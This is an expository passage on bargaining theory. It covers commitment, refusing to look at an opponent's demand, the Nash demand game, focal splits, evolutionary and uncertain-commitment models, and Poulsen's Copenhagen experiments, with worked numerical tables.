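When the two meet repeatedly, it also matters whether Ann knows what Ben saw. If both see the same blurred signal, it is informative enough and they care enough about the future, Ben can hold Ann to less than the whole pie. He has to reject any claim that looks too high, and if he lets one pass, they risk permanent conflict. Wolitzky likens this to the trip wires that Schelling thought essential to deterrence. If only Ben sees the signal, nobody can tell when he has let a claim pass, and for a large class of strategies he can't deter Ann from claiming everything. He can still keep conflict rare if both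 are patient. (When both sides make claims, a player also gains from seeing the other's less clearly.)

### Unseen, too late or not believed

A commitment that the other side never sees can't change what the other side does, so it can only do harm or make no difference, unless the other side expected it and was responding to that expectation. When Kahn's driver throws away his steering wheel unseen, he gains nothing if his opponent was going to swerve anyway, and he loses the chance to save himself if his opponent was going to drive on.

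When Schelling's letters cross, both parties eventually see and believe each other's commitments. Ben may have Ann's signature in front of him and be certain that she will take nothing under $9, but he signed his own letter yesterday, so better evidence would not help him. A faster messenger could have prevented the deadlock by reaching Ben before he signed, and someone with the power to release him from his oath could still end it.

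Disbelief, the problem with Tsipras's red lines, is easier to repair, because the other side can still give way if something changes its mind. Kahn wrote in 1962 that a reckless leader with nuclear weapons would have a great advantage in bargaining if he could convince others that he was mad. In the same book, quoted in a collection of his remarks from the Hudson Institute, he ruled out this tactic for the United States. He thought a democracy allied with other democracies had to look prudent even when making nuclear threats.

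Lee claims that no powerful agent can turn itself into a rock so convincingly that others know it in time. An agent might bind itself early but have no way to prove it, or have perfect proof that arrives after the others have committed themselves. Either problem would defeat the rock in a particular case, but it is much harder to show that one or the other must always happen. The experienced followers in Berlin acted on signals they knew might be false, which suggests that a rock may not need perfect proof.

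## Refusing to look at the other side's demand

Ben can also benefit from being unable to see Ann's demand clearly. Her demand for $9 can affect what he writes only if he learns of it first, so he can try to avoid reading her slip until he has written his own figure. Lee calls this self-blindfolding.

### The party that no message can reach

Schelling noticed this advantage when he imagined people bargaining by letter. He thought that if only one of them could receive letters, the one who couldn't might well have the advantage, provided the other knew. Suppose Ben is travelling and can send letters but not receive them. Ann knows her letters can't stop him from signing a demand for $9. If she signs a demand for $9 too, they may deadlock, whereas she gets $1 if she waits for his letter.

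Ben wins here because his letter still reaches Ann, which in effect makes him the first mover. If his letter couldn't reach her in time either, neither would know the other's demand, and they would be playing the Nash demand game. Ben would escape Ann's ultimatum but couldn't impose one of his own.

Schelling described other kinds of useful ignorance. If Ann knows that the ceremony she uses to bind herself means nothing to Ben, she can't expect it to restrain him. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Schelling suggested a law, perhaps impractical, that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars are similarly protected from threats about other tariffs.

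Each of these defences has to be in place before the other side commits itself. Schelling warned that it does no good to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat the sender can't withdraw. If Ann has already sworn to take no less than $9, Ben's absence can't change her mind.

Not knowing the time can help a party too. In the model of *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), two parties must choose between two courses of action before a deadline, and neither can pay the other to accept the one it likes less. One party has lost track of the time. It would accept even a bad offer if it knew the deadline had come, but because it doesn't know, it may refuse in the hope of a better one. The other party may therefore concede near the deadline to keep the talks from collapsing.

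### What a visible blindfold does to the game

Poulsen studied self-blindfolding with a version of the demand game. Before Ann writes anything, Ben decides irrevocably whether he will see her demand, and Ann learns his decision. She then writes her demand, and Ben writes his, with or without having seen hers.

If Ben has chosen to look, Ann writes $9 or $10, and he gets at most $1. If he has chosen not to look, he can't respond to her figure, so they are playing the Nash demand game, as if they had written at the same time. Poulsen assumes that they would then each ask for $5, although the game has other equilibria and a player who hasn't looked can't be sure of that one. On this assumption, Ben does better not to look, and Ann, who can see that he won't, writes $5.

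Refusing to look can work even if Ben expects less than half. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009), a revised account of the same study, credits a referee with the point that any equilibrium of the blind game is enough if it gives Ben at least the smallest unit of money. If he expects $3 without looking and $1 with looking, he should refuse to look. But he and Ann might expect different equilibria and end up with nothing.

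If Ann can't see whether Ben looks at her demand, he should look. He can then ask for exactly what her demand leaves, while without looking, he would have to guess that amount to do as well. Ann can work this out, so she expects him to look and writes $9. If he has refused to look and writes $5, both get nothing. Refusing to look is therefore also a commitment, and like Ann's, it works only if the other side can see it in time.

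There is also an equilibrium in which Ann always writes $5 and Ben never looks, even though she can't see whether he does. Poulsen sets it aside because looking could never hurt Ben and would help him if Ann ever wrote something else. This argument fails if Ben must pay even a one-cent fee to look, of the kind Morgan and Várdy studied, because if he is sure that Ann has written $5, he would rather save the cent.

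### Four versions in Copenhagen

The experiment in which second players always saw the first demand was one of four treatments that Poulsen ran in Copenhagen in 2006, with 254 participants. In the other three, second players could choose whether to look. In one, with 72 participants, the first player learned of this choice before making a demand. In another, with 44, the second player also chose beforehand, but the first player didn't know the choice when making a demand. In the last, with 64, the second player chose only after the first had made a demand. The other rules were the same as before, with 100 points to divide in each of 15 rounds. Both players saw all the choices after each round.

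When the choice was visible, more than 60 per cent of second players looked in the early rounds, which theory says is a mistake. Towards the end, fewer than 15 per cent did. When first players couldn't see the choice, most second players looked, as theory predicts they should. These are the averages over all rounds, in points:

| Choice to look | Second player looks | Share of pairings | First player asks | Second player asks | First player earns | Second player earns |
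|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 71% | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Visible | Yes | 29% | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, made first | No | 18% | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Hidden, made first | Yes | 82% | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Hidden, made after the demand | No | 11% | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| Hidden, made after the demand | Yes | 89% | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

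Second players visibly refused to look in 382 pairings, and in 343 of these the first player asked for exactly half. Only five first players asked for more than half, so there is little sign that they resented the refusal. The pair failed to agree in 26 cases, and in at least 21 of those the second player had asked for more than half.

Poulsen's text gives the earnings of second players who visibly looked as 34.6 points, but his table gives 31.2. Only the lower figure fits his reported total of 77.1 points for the two players together, and only that figure appears in the 2009 revision. (Second players in the treatment with no choice earned 34.6, so he may have copied the number from the wrong row.) With the corrected figure, looking cost a second player about 15 points, or 54 cents, a round.

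That comparison is imperfect because players chose whether to look, and those who looked may have differed in other ways. A fairer comparison is with the 34.6 points that second players earned when they had to look. By that measure, not looking still gained them nearly 12 points. First players earned about 46 points whether or not their partners visibly looked. They asked for more from partners who looked, but those partners refused often enough to cancel the gain.

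Second players who refused to look did worse than those who looked when first players didn't know about the refusal. First players still asked for about 60 points, while second players who refused to look asked for about half, so the two demands often added up to more than the total available. In the treatment where second players made the hidden choice first, those who refused to look earned 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who looked.

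In theory, it doesn't matter whether the second player makes a hidden choice before or after the first player's demand. At first, somewhat more people refused to look when they had to choose before the demand, but the difference had disappeared by about the ninth round.

Many people began by looking even though it hurt them. Poulsen attributes this to a habit of wanting information, which is useful in most of life, and which people have to unlearn here. Poulsen and Roos found that the share refusing to look in the visible treatment rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round. Players who had earned more when they didn't look were more likely to refuse again. Their journal article, *Do people make strategic commitments?* (2010), concludes that players learn to avoid the information, but only after substantial time.

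People may learn more slowly in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Miguel Fonseca, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann, in which firms chose whether to set their output early or wait to see what a rival did. Waiting was always the worse choice, but many participants waited, and the proportion who did so fell very slowly.

People may also have other reasons for refusing to look. Poulsen describes an Ultimatum Game that he ran with a colleague, Tan, in which responders set the smallest offer they would accept and proposers could see this figure for free. Many proposers chose not to see it and offered half. Responders couldn't react to this choice, so it can't have been a tactic for influencing them. These proposers may just have wanted to be fair.

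### When the first mover only suspects a blindfold

Outside a laboratory, Ann will often be unsure whether Ben has looked. Suppose she thinks there is a probability b that he is blind, in which case he asks for half, and that otherwise he looks and takes whatever she leaves. Treat the pie as 1. If she asks for half, she gets 0.5 either way. If she asks for a larger share, x, she gets it only when he looks, so her average is (1 − b)x. The larger demand is better only if

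b < 1 − 0.5/x.

A demand for 65 per cent is therefore worth making if Ann thinks the chance of a blindfold is below about 23 per cent. For a demand of 90 per cent, the limit is 44 per cent. Larger demands are harder to deter because Ann gives up the same half to make them but gets more if Ben looks.

This assumes that a Ben who looks always gives in. When second players in Copenhagen had to look, many refused large demands. Poulsen and Roos give rough refusal rates, which lead to these results for a pie of $10:

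| Ann asks for | Limit on b if lookers always give in | Lookers who refused | Ann's average if everyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.50 | 23% | 22% | $5.07 |
| $7.00 | 29% | 32% | $4.76 |
| $7.50 | 33% | 35% | $4.88 |
| $8.00 | 38% | 70% | $2.40 |

If everyone accepts an even split, Ann is sure to get $5 by asking for half. Of these four demands, only $6.50 earns her more, by just seven cents. Once she allows for refusals at these rates, asking for half becomes the better choice when the probability of a blindfold is just over 1 per cent, rather than 23 per cent.

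Poulsen's results fit this calculation. When all second players had to look at the demand, first players earned the most by asking for 60 points. When second players could decide after the demand was made whether to look at it, about 11 per cent didn't look, and first players earned the most by asking for 50. But first players still asked for 59.5 points on average. Second players who looked earned 34.6 points, no more than when everyone had to look.

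Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) made this uncertainty part of the rules in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*. The first player in their experiment knew only the probability that the second would learn of the demand. The two played the Ultimatum Game if the second player learned of it, and the Nash demand game if not. Poulsen and Roos conjecture that a second player who could openly choose this probability would set it to zero. By the formula above, he wouldn't have to go that far. Even if Ann could get the whole pie when Ben looked, a 50 per cent chance that he hadn't looked would make demanding it no better for her than asking for half.

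### Seeing less when the two take turns

In Wolitzky's version of the Ultimatum Game, Ann claims the whole pie and Ben can't make a claim of his own, so he gets nothing no matter how poorly he sees her claim. Wolitzky also analysed a game in which the two take turns making demands until one accepts. In that game, Ben benefits from seeing Ann's demands less clearly and from her seeing his more clearly.

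A simpler game that Wolitzky uses to explain this result has no blur, but some demands go astray. Suppose money loses a tenth of its value with each turn and Ann makes the first demand. Wolitzky's formula gives these averages for a $10 pie:

| Demands that go astray | Ann's average | Ben's average | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.26 | $4.74 | $0 |
| Half of Ann's | $2.63 | $6.87 | $0.50 |
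| Half of Ben's | $7.63 | $2.37 | $0 |
| Half of each side's | $4.78 | $4.31 | $0.91 |

When half of Ann's demands never reach Ben, refusing his demand is less attractive to her, because her next demand may not reach him. She therefore accepts less, and Ben can ask for more. If Ben's demands fail to reach Ann just as often, he loses this advantage, and the delay hurts them both.

The full result is harder to prove because the players choose how often to refuse a blurred demand. Wolitzky considers equilibria in which each player makes the same demand every time and accepts any demand that looks modest enough. There may be more than one such equilibrium, and his comparison covers only the best and the worst for each player. He also assumes that both players are equally patient and that the errors don't depend on the size of the demand.

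When neither side sees the other's demand clearly, delay can destroy much of the pie's value. If the standard deviation of the error is as large as the pie and money again loses a tenth of its value each turn, each demand has less than a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, and about half the pie's value is lost to delay, by Wolitzky's equations. He suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive may have both advantages, since it can write clear contracts while its partners know that it won't pay much attention to their counteroffers.

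### What a blindfold costs and what it can't keep out

By not looking, Ben gives up information that could be useful. If Ann has asked for only $3, he could have taken $7 instead of $5. He does worse if Ann can't respond to his refusal to look. Suppose a proportion r of the people he meets are rocks that always demand $9, while the others demand $9 if he looks and $5 if he visibly doesn't. If he looks, he gets $1 from everyone. If he refuses to look and asks for $5, he averages 5(1 − r) dollars. Refusing is better on average as long as fewer than 80 per cent of the people he meets are rocks, but he loses the $1 he could have had from each rock.

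A demand may also come with facts that Ben needs, such as what an employer can afford. He could ask someone he trusts to pass on the facts without the amount demanded, although a capable reader may be able to infer the amount from them.

Ben also has to prove that he hasn't looked, which can be harder than proving that he has made a bet. He can show Ann the contract for a bet, but a glance at her slip leaves no evidence. Once she has written her demand, he loses nothing by peeking, so she has reason to doubt his promise not to. Poulsen's computer solved this problem by keeping the demand off the screen. A sealed-bid procedure solves it for both sides if neither can open an envelope until both have handed theirs in.

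Ben can still guess Ann's demand even if he can't see it at all. In Wolitzky's one-shot game, he sees her claim imperfectly but can still work out what it is. If Ann asks everyone for $9 and Ben has heard about it, he doesn't need to read her slip. Once he thinks the chance that she has written $9 is above 80 per cent, he does better to write $1 than $5, just as if he had looked. Artificial agents that can predict each other have the same problem, since one that declines to simulate another in detail may still be able to guess its demand.

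Refusing to look therefore works best against someone whose demand isn't yet fixed. If Ann knows that Ben won't see her figure and will ask for half, she has no reason to bind herself to $9. If she was built to demand $9, or bound herself before she learned that he wouldn't look, his refusal can't change her demand, and he may be able to guess it anyway.

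## When both sides commit unseen: demands that fit together

If Ann and Ben each write a demand without seeing the other's, neither can win by moving first, but they still have to avoid asking for more than $10 between them. Lee's last step is to choose an ultimatum that will fit with other people's, and Lee suggests half. Most people would probably write $5 anyway, though it is surprisingly hard to show that they should.

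### Why the rules leave the split open

If the pie is 1 and Ben demands 1 − x, Ann can do no better than to demand x, and Ben can do no better than 1 − x if she does. This holds for any x from 0 to 1, so every pair of demands that adds up to the whole pie is an equilibrium of the Nash demand game. With a $10 pie, there are eleven such equilibria if demands are in whole dollars and 1,001 if they are in cents.

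The symmetry between Ann and Ben does not guarantee that both will demand $5. It is the only figure both can write without a clash or a leftover, but two identical players can also randomise in the same way. Suppose each writes $4 two-thirds of the time and $6 otherwise. A demand for $4 always fits, so it earns $4. A demand for $6 fits only when the other player writes $4, so it also earns $4 on average. A demand for $5 fits only as often as one for $6, so it earns just $3.33 on average. Neither player can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium, although they clash one time in nine.

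Ann and Ben can do much worse, even if both are rational and follow the same strategy. If each writes $9 with probability 8/9 and $1 otherwise, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Yet each earns only $1 on average, and 79 per cent of the time their demands clash and both get nothing.

### What everyone expects

Any of these splits can become what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome both sides choose because each expects the other to. Myerson uses this to explain how ideas of justice can influence people who don't care about justice. If Ann and Ben both know that custom entitles her to $6, a completely selfish Ben writes $4, because demanding $5 would get him nothing. A leader whose authority both recognise can have the same effect by announcing a split.

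The focal split depends on custom and need not be half. Harsanyi and Selten hoped to remove this dependence with a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any theorist could see his own rule as self-enforcing once everyone had accepted it. Both "demand half" and "the older player gets $7" would be self-enforcing in this way.

Myerson imagines two islands where people play the same game. On one they play a good equilibrium, which gives each player 50, and on the other a bad one, which gives each player 20. Someone on the bad island who behaves as people do on the good one gets 0. Another custom would be better for everybody, but he can't change the custom alone. In the same way, a newcomer who writes down a demand for $5 on an island where newcomers always get $3 gets nothing.

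Demanding half has an advantage when the players share no history, because both can work it out from the symmetry of the problem without knowing whose customs apply. This helps only if they agree on what they are dividing.

### A pie of uncertain size

In 1953, John Nash argued for a particular solution without relying on custom. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) explains that he used a game of simultaneous demands and added outside uncertainty. One way to add it is to suppose that neither player knows exactly how large the pie is.

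Let G be the chance that the pie is large enough to cover both demands. If Ann asks for x and Ben for y, her average payoff is x × G. Asking for slightly more brings her the extra amount with probability G, but it also lowers G, which puts her whole x at risk. Call the rate at which G falls g. At Ann's best demand, these effects balance, so

G = x × g.

For Ben, the same reasoning gives G = y × g. G and g depend only on the total, so they are the same for both players, and therefore x = y.

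An uneven split fails because the player with the larger share has more to lose. If Ann is asking for $8.80 and Ben for $0.98, an extra cent from either adds the same risk of a clash, but a clash would cost Ann about nine times as much. So she has more reason than Ben to lower her demand, and he has more reason to raise his. Rasmusen uses the same intuition in a model where players choose how tough to be. Being tougher can win a player a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and in equilibrium two players of equal bargaining strength split the pie in half.

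If the size of the pie is normally distributed with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of ten cents, each side asks for about $4.88, and the two demands add up to more than the pie 0.7 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of $1, each asks for $4.41, and the demands exceed the pie 12 per cent of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach $5.

This explains why half might be special even without a custom. But it requires both players to have the same estimate of how the pie varies and to expect each other to reason this way. If both can see that there is $10 to divide, it isn't obvious why they should act as if there might be $9.

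### Habits that spread

Evolutionary models assume less reasoning by the players. Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, contrasts the Ultimatum Game with the symmetric game from the opening chapter of his *Evolution of the Social Contract*. There he treats a demand as a habit that spreads through a population when it earns more than average and declines when it earns less.

Suppose a population has modest players who always ask for $4, fair players who ask for $5 and greedy players who ask for $6. They meet at random. Modest players always get their $4. Fair players get $5 unless they meet a greedy one, and greedy players get $6 only from modest ones.

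If a third of the population starts with each habit, modest players earn $4, fair players $3.33 and greedy players $2, so the greedy habit declines fastest. Once fewer than one player in five is greedy, fair players earn more than modest ones and eventually take over.

Now suppose that 60 per cent start out modest, 10 per cent fair and 30 per cent greedy. Modest players again earn $4, but fair players earn $3.50 and greedy ones $3.60. The fair habit dies out, and the population settles at two-thirds modest and one-third greedy, where everyone earns $4 on average. A lone fair player would earn only $3.33, so the fair habit can't return. Ann and Ben randomised in the same proportions earlier, and the two surviving habits complement each other like the obstinate types in Abreu and Sethi's model.

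Random meeting keeps the fair players out. Suppose instead that players meet someone with their own habit a certain proportion of the time, as might happen if habits run in families or neighbourhoods, and otherwise meet people at random. Fair players gain from this because they get $5 each when they meet, while greedy players get nothing when they meet each other. In this example, a few fair players can invade once that proportion exceeds about 13 per cent.

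Peyton Young's 1993 model adds memory and mistakes. For example, members of two classes, such as landlords and tenants, might divide $10 whenever they meet. Each landlord remembers some of the tenants' recent demands and writes the best reply to them, and tenants do the same with landlords' demands. Occasionally somebody writes a random figure instead. A run of these mistakes can overturn a customary split, and in the long run the population spends most of its time at the custom that takes the most mistakes to overturn.

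Suppose landlords usually get $9. If one in nine of the tenants a landlord remembers asked for $2 instead of $1, he does as well by asking for $8, which will always fit, as by asking for $9. If more than one in nine did, he lowers his demand. At an even split, more than one in five would have to ask for an extra dollar. The smallest proportion of mistakes that can dislodge each custom is as follows:

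| Custom | Mistakes needed in a bargainer's memory |
|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 20% |
| $6 and $4 | 17% |
| $7 and $3 | 14% |
| $8 and $2 | 13% |
| $9 and $1 | 11% |

If mistakes are rare, the long run may be so long that a $7 and $3 custom outlasts everybody who lives under it. Young also found that separate classes can settle permanently on an uneven split. A class gets less if its members are more cautious about risk, and more if they remember more past bargains. If people sometimes switch classes, as when a landlord becomes a tenant, the even split returns.

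### What to ask for when the other side is only roughly predictable

Suppose Ann has no theory of how Ben thinks, only an estimate of what he will write. She thinks he will probably ask for about half, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 per cent of the pie. She should maximise x times the chance that he asks for at most 1 − x. For a $10 pie, this gives:

| Ann asks for | Chance that it fits | Ann's average |
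|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | 16% | $0.87 |
| $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $4.50 | 84% | $3.79 |
| $4.20 | 95% | $3.97 |
| $4.00 | 98% | $3.91 |
| $3.50 | 99.9% | $3.50 |

Her best demand is about $4.20, or 0.42 of the pie. At $5 she has only an even chance of getting anything, and asking for ten cents less raises it to 58 per cent. Even when the standard deviation is only ten cents, she should ask for no more than $4.76.

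If Ben reasons the same way, they leave $1.60 unclaimed. But if he expects her to ask for $4.20, give or take 50 cents, he should ask for $4.96. The calculation is good advice for someone with Ann's beliefs, but it can't describe two players who each know the other is following it. If each expects the other to aim for the same figure and miss by 50 cents or so, both should aim for about $4.59.

People in the laboratory don't seem to be this cautious. When second players in Copenhagen visibly refused to look, first players nearly always asked for half and averaged about 46 points out of 100, more than they could have earned by asking for 42. Actual demands clustered at exactly 50 instead of spreading around it in a bell shape, so asking for 49 was hardly any safer than asking for 50. A strong focal point removes much of the reason to ask for less than half.

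Chlaß and Miettinen tested simultaneous commitments by two players in slightly different positions, who had €12 to divide. In one treatment, each player first committed to the least they would take, without seeing the other's figure. The computer then showed them both commitments, and the proposer offered a division. Players could not break their commitments and never met the same partner twice. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

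Any pair of commitments that adds up to exactly €12 and gives the proposer at least €2 can be an equilibrium here. But the proposer doesn't need to commit, because he can wait to see what the responder has insisted on, offer exactly that and keep the rest. By this reasoning, the responder should commit to €10 and the proposer should leave himself free to accept €2.

Instead, both sides committed to about half. In later rounds almost every pair reached an agreement, whereas refusals remained common among other participants, who played an ordinary Ultimatum Game. Even when only responders could commit, which favoured them, they asked for about half or a little more. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the results best.

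### A penalty that grows with the overlap

In the Nash demand game, both players get nothing if their demands exceed the total by even a cent. In *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, Lee proposes a softer rule for bargainers who can destroy part of each other's share. If both demand 51 per cent, each first cuts the other's share to the 49 per cent that his own demand leaves. Each then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which his own falls short of 51. This second penalty increases the other side's shortfall, so that side destroys a little more in return. The process ends with 47 per cent each.

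Let Ann demand a and Ben demand b, with a + b greater than 1, and call their final shares A and B. If k is the extra amount that each destroys per unit of shortfall, then

A = 1 − b − k(b − B)

B = 1 − a − k(a − A).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

A = (1 − b − ka) / (1 − k).

When both make the same demand, d, each therefore ends up with (1 − d(1 + k)) / (1 − k). If d is 0.51 and k is 0.5, each ends up with 0.47.

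The formula also explains why the second penalty matters. If k is zero, Ann's own demand drops out and she gets 1 − b whatever she asks for. She can demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who wants only 30, and if she doesn't, she still gets as much as any lower demand would have brought her. Once k is above zero, each extra point in a demand that already overlaps costs her k/(1 − k) points. When Ben demands 51 per cent, the results are these:

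| Ann demands | k = 0: Ann gets | k = 0: Ben gets | k = 0.5: Ann gets | k = 0.5: Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| 51% | 49% | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| 60% | 49% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
| 70% | 49% | 30% | 28% | 9% |

Lee's choice of one half for k works well when Ann is unsure what Ben will demand. Asking for another point gains her a point if her demand fits and loses her k/(1 − k) points if it doesn't, so she should raise her demand until the chance that it fits has fallen to k. If k is one half and Ben's demand is spread evenly either side of 50 per cent, she should ask for 50. If his demands have a standard deviation of 5 points, she should ask for about 56 per cent when k is 0.1 and about 47 when k is 0.75. With k at one half she also earns more than under the ordinary rules, about $4.60 out of $10 on average instead of $3.97.

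The scheme also deals with demands that leave something over. If both ask for 45 per cent, a tenth of the pie remains, and each has a backup commitment to take 4.9 points of it. (If the same proportion applies to every gap, asking for too little becomes cheaper and Ann's best demand falls to about 48 per cent.)

None of this singles out the even split, however. For any k strictly between zero and one, if Ann can predict a demand, she still does best by asking for exactly what it leaves, so a split of $9 and $1 remains an equilibrium. By 16 April 2025, Lee was making the narrower claim that the scheme could keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

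It also works only with commitment. If both have demanded 51 per cent and only Ben applies the second penalty, Ann gets 48 per cent instead of 47, so she would rather not apply hers. And the damage grows quickly. When k is one half and both demand two-thirds, nothing is left.

### When both want an even split but mean different things

Ann and Ben might both be sincerely committed to fairness and still clash. Suppose Ann values every dollar equally, while Ben values his first few dollars much more than his last few. If the pie is 1 and Ann's share is x, let her utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to her, be x, and let Ben's be the square root of 1 − x.

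The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of gains, here x√(1 − x). This is largest when 2(1 − x) = x, so Ann gets 0.667. Nash's argument, in which the size of the pie is uncertain, gives the same division. When the players' utilities differ, the one who would suffer more from losing what he already has, relative to what he would gain from a little more, is more cautious and settles for less.

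The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible utility. Each would get a utility of 1 from the whole pie, so the condition is x = √(1 − x), and Ann gets 0.618, compared with 0.5 from an equal split of the money.

All three treat the players even-handedly in some sense. An equal split requires no knowledge of anyone's utility, and it ignores how much each player needs the money. Nash's solution takes account of both players' utilities, but it gives the smaller share to Ben because he values his first dollars so highly, which he may not think fair. These are the total demands on a $10 pie when each player asks for what his or her own standard allows:

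| | Ben: Nash, $3.33 | Ben: Kalai–Smorodinsky, $3.82 | Ben: equal money, $5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Nash, $6.67** | $10.00 | $10.49 | $11.67 |
| **Ann: Kalai–Smorodinsky, $6.18** | $9.51 | $10.00 | $11.18 |
| **Ann: equal money, $5.00** | $8.33 | $8.82 | $10.00 |

Commitments to a standard clash whenever each side holds the one that favors them. If Ann is committed to Nash's solution and Ben to equal money, the Nash demand game leaves both with nothing. Under Lee's scheme with k at one half, Ann would get $3.33 and Ben $1.67, so they would lose half the money because they honestly disagree about what "even" means. They can avoid any loss only by agreeing on the standard beforehand.

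Bargaining theory may not settle the disagreement, because different bargaining procedures support different standards. As Dutta recounts, Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that taking turns to make offers leads to the Nash solution. Dutta's own model leads instead to Kalai's 1977 solution, which gives Ann 0.618 in this example if the two must gain equally.

Even the same procedure, alternating offers, can support both Nash's solution and Kalai's. Tai-Wei Hu and Guillaume Rocheteau found in 2020 that if the players cut the pie into many pieces and take turns making offers over one piece at a time, the result approaches Kalai's solution instead of Nash's. Ann and Ben could therefore each find a respectable model that supports the share they already wanted. Dutta doubts, however, that many real negotiations proceed piece by piece in this way.

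Laboratory evidence gives some support to an equal split of the money. In the experiment with €12, the proposer had €2 to fall back on, so dividing the gains from agreement equally would have given him €7 and the responder €5. Instead, the players mostly committed to about half of the whole sum. But each player's share differed by only €1 between the two splits, and the experiment didn't measure how much the players valued money.

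### Why rational bargainers may still ask for too much

So far in the demand game, commitments have always held. The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that commitments that may not hold can make some risk of an impasse unavoidable, though one might expect them to reduce that risk.

*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes Crawford's model, in which two players make their demands without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. Each then learns only his own potential loss and decides whether to stick to his demand. In the simplest version, a player is stuck with probability q, because he would lose too much by backing down, and otherwise he can back down without losing anything.

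Suppose q is 0.3 and both plan to ask for $5. If Ann asks for $7 instead, four things can happen:

| | Probability | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann is stuck | 21% | $7 |
| Only Ben is stuck | 21% | $5 |
| Neither is stuck, and both back down | 49% | $6 |
| Both are stuck | 9% | $0 |

When both back down, each takes what the other offered and they share the rest equally, so Ann gets $6. Her average is $5.46, so she gains by abandoning the even split. Ben can reason the same way. Dutta proves that when q is below one half, no pair of compatible demands can be an equilibrium, because at least one player will always want to ask for more. In one equilibrium, each demands (1 + q)/2 of the pie, or $6.50 in this example. They end in an impasse 9 per cent of the time and average $4.55 each. Both would be better off if they could promise to ask for only $5.

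Each side is tempted to demand too much because the other may turn out to be free to retreat. When q is high, a side that asks for too much is likely to meet an opponent who cannot back down, and an equilibrium with compatible demands usually exists. Weak commitments therefore make some conflict unavoidable, although an impasse is also rare when q is low.

### How a small cost of commitment changes things

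Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2008 by adding a small cost of attempting to commit. In their model, an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, again called q, and a player whose attempt fails has to be flexible. If only one side is committed, the other takes what is left. If neither is committed, we can suppose they split the money evenly.

Suppose Ann and Ben each plan to commit to demanding $5. Ann can get $5 without committing, because Ben will leave her that much if his commitment holds, and they will split the money evenly if it doesn't. She can save the cost of committing by staying flexible. But if she stays flexible, Ben should demand everything. And since his commitment might fail, Ann should then try to commit to everything herself, because she might be the only one to succeed.

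When Ben tries for all $10, a flexible Ann gets $5 if his attempt fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 5(1 − q) dollars. If she also tries for $10, she averages 5(1 − q²) before costs. The difference is 5q(1 − q), so she tries whenever the attempt costs less than that:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of impasse | Each player's average before costs | Most an attempt can cost and still be worth making |
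|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | $4.95 | $0.45 |
| 50% | 25% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 90% | 81% | $0.95 | $0.45 |
| 99% | 98% | $0.10 | $0.05 |

When commitments nearly always succeed, trying to claim everything nearly always ends in disaster, but not trying is even worse. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain that even small loopholes in an opponent's commitment give a player reason to bet on being the only one to succeed.

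The bet makes no sense without a loophole. If Ben is certain to be committed to demanding everything, Ann gets nothing whether she commits or not, so her best reply is to stay flexible and save the cost of committing. Ben then gets nearly everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that when commitment is irrevocable and has a small cost, one party takes the whole surplus in both equilibria in which neither party randomises.

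In the only symmetric equilibrium, by contrast, the players randomise and probably end in an impasse. If committing costs ten cents, each player commits 98 per cent of the time, which leaves the other indifferent between demanding everything and staying flexible. They then clash about 96 per cent of the time. A bargainer who knew that the other would commit could safely stay flexible, but two people in identical positions have no obvious way to decide which of them should.

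Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen's model produces conflict too easily because it assumes that a player whose attempt to commit fails has to give way, whatever the other does. A player who would lose little by giving way will still hold out if he expects his opponent to give way first. Dutta instead lets the cost of backing down take any value over a wide range, and both players learn both costs with only a tiny error. He finds no impasse in equilibrium if the players face the same cost, or if they have separate costs and high costs are likely enough. Larger demands become less attractive in this version because they make it harder for the other side to concede, as in his later work on concession costs.

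How long a commitment lasts also matters. Miettinen and Perea study players who take turns making offers and can commit, at a small cost, for only one round at a time. The player about to make an offer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because she can offer the other exactly what he insists on and keep the rest. He therefore insists on as much as she would concede to avoid waiting another round. If a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today, they agree at once, and the proposer gets about $4.74 of $10 and the responder $5.26, the reverse of the usual result.

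Longer commitments can bring back the delay. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last until they decay at a random time. The players begin with incompatible demands and wait for one side's commitment to decay. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms.

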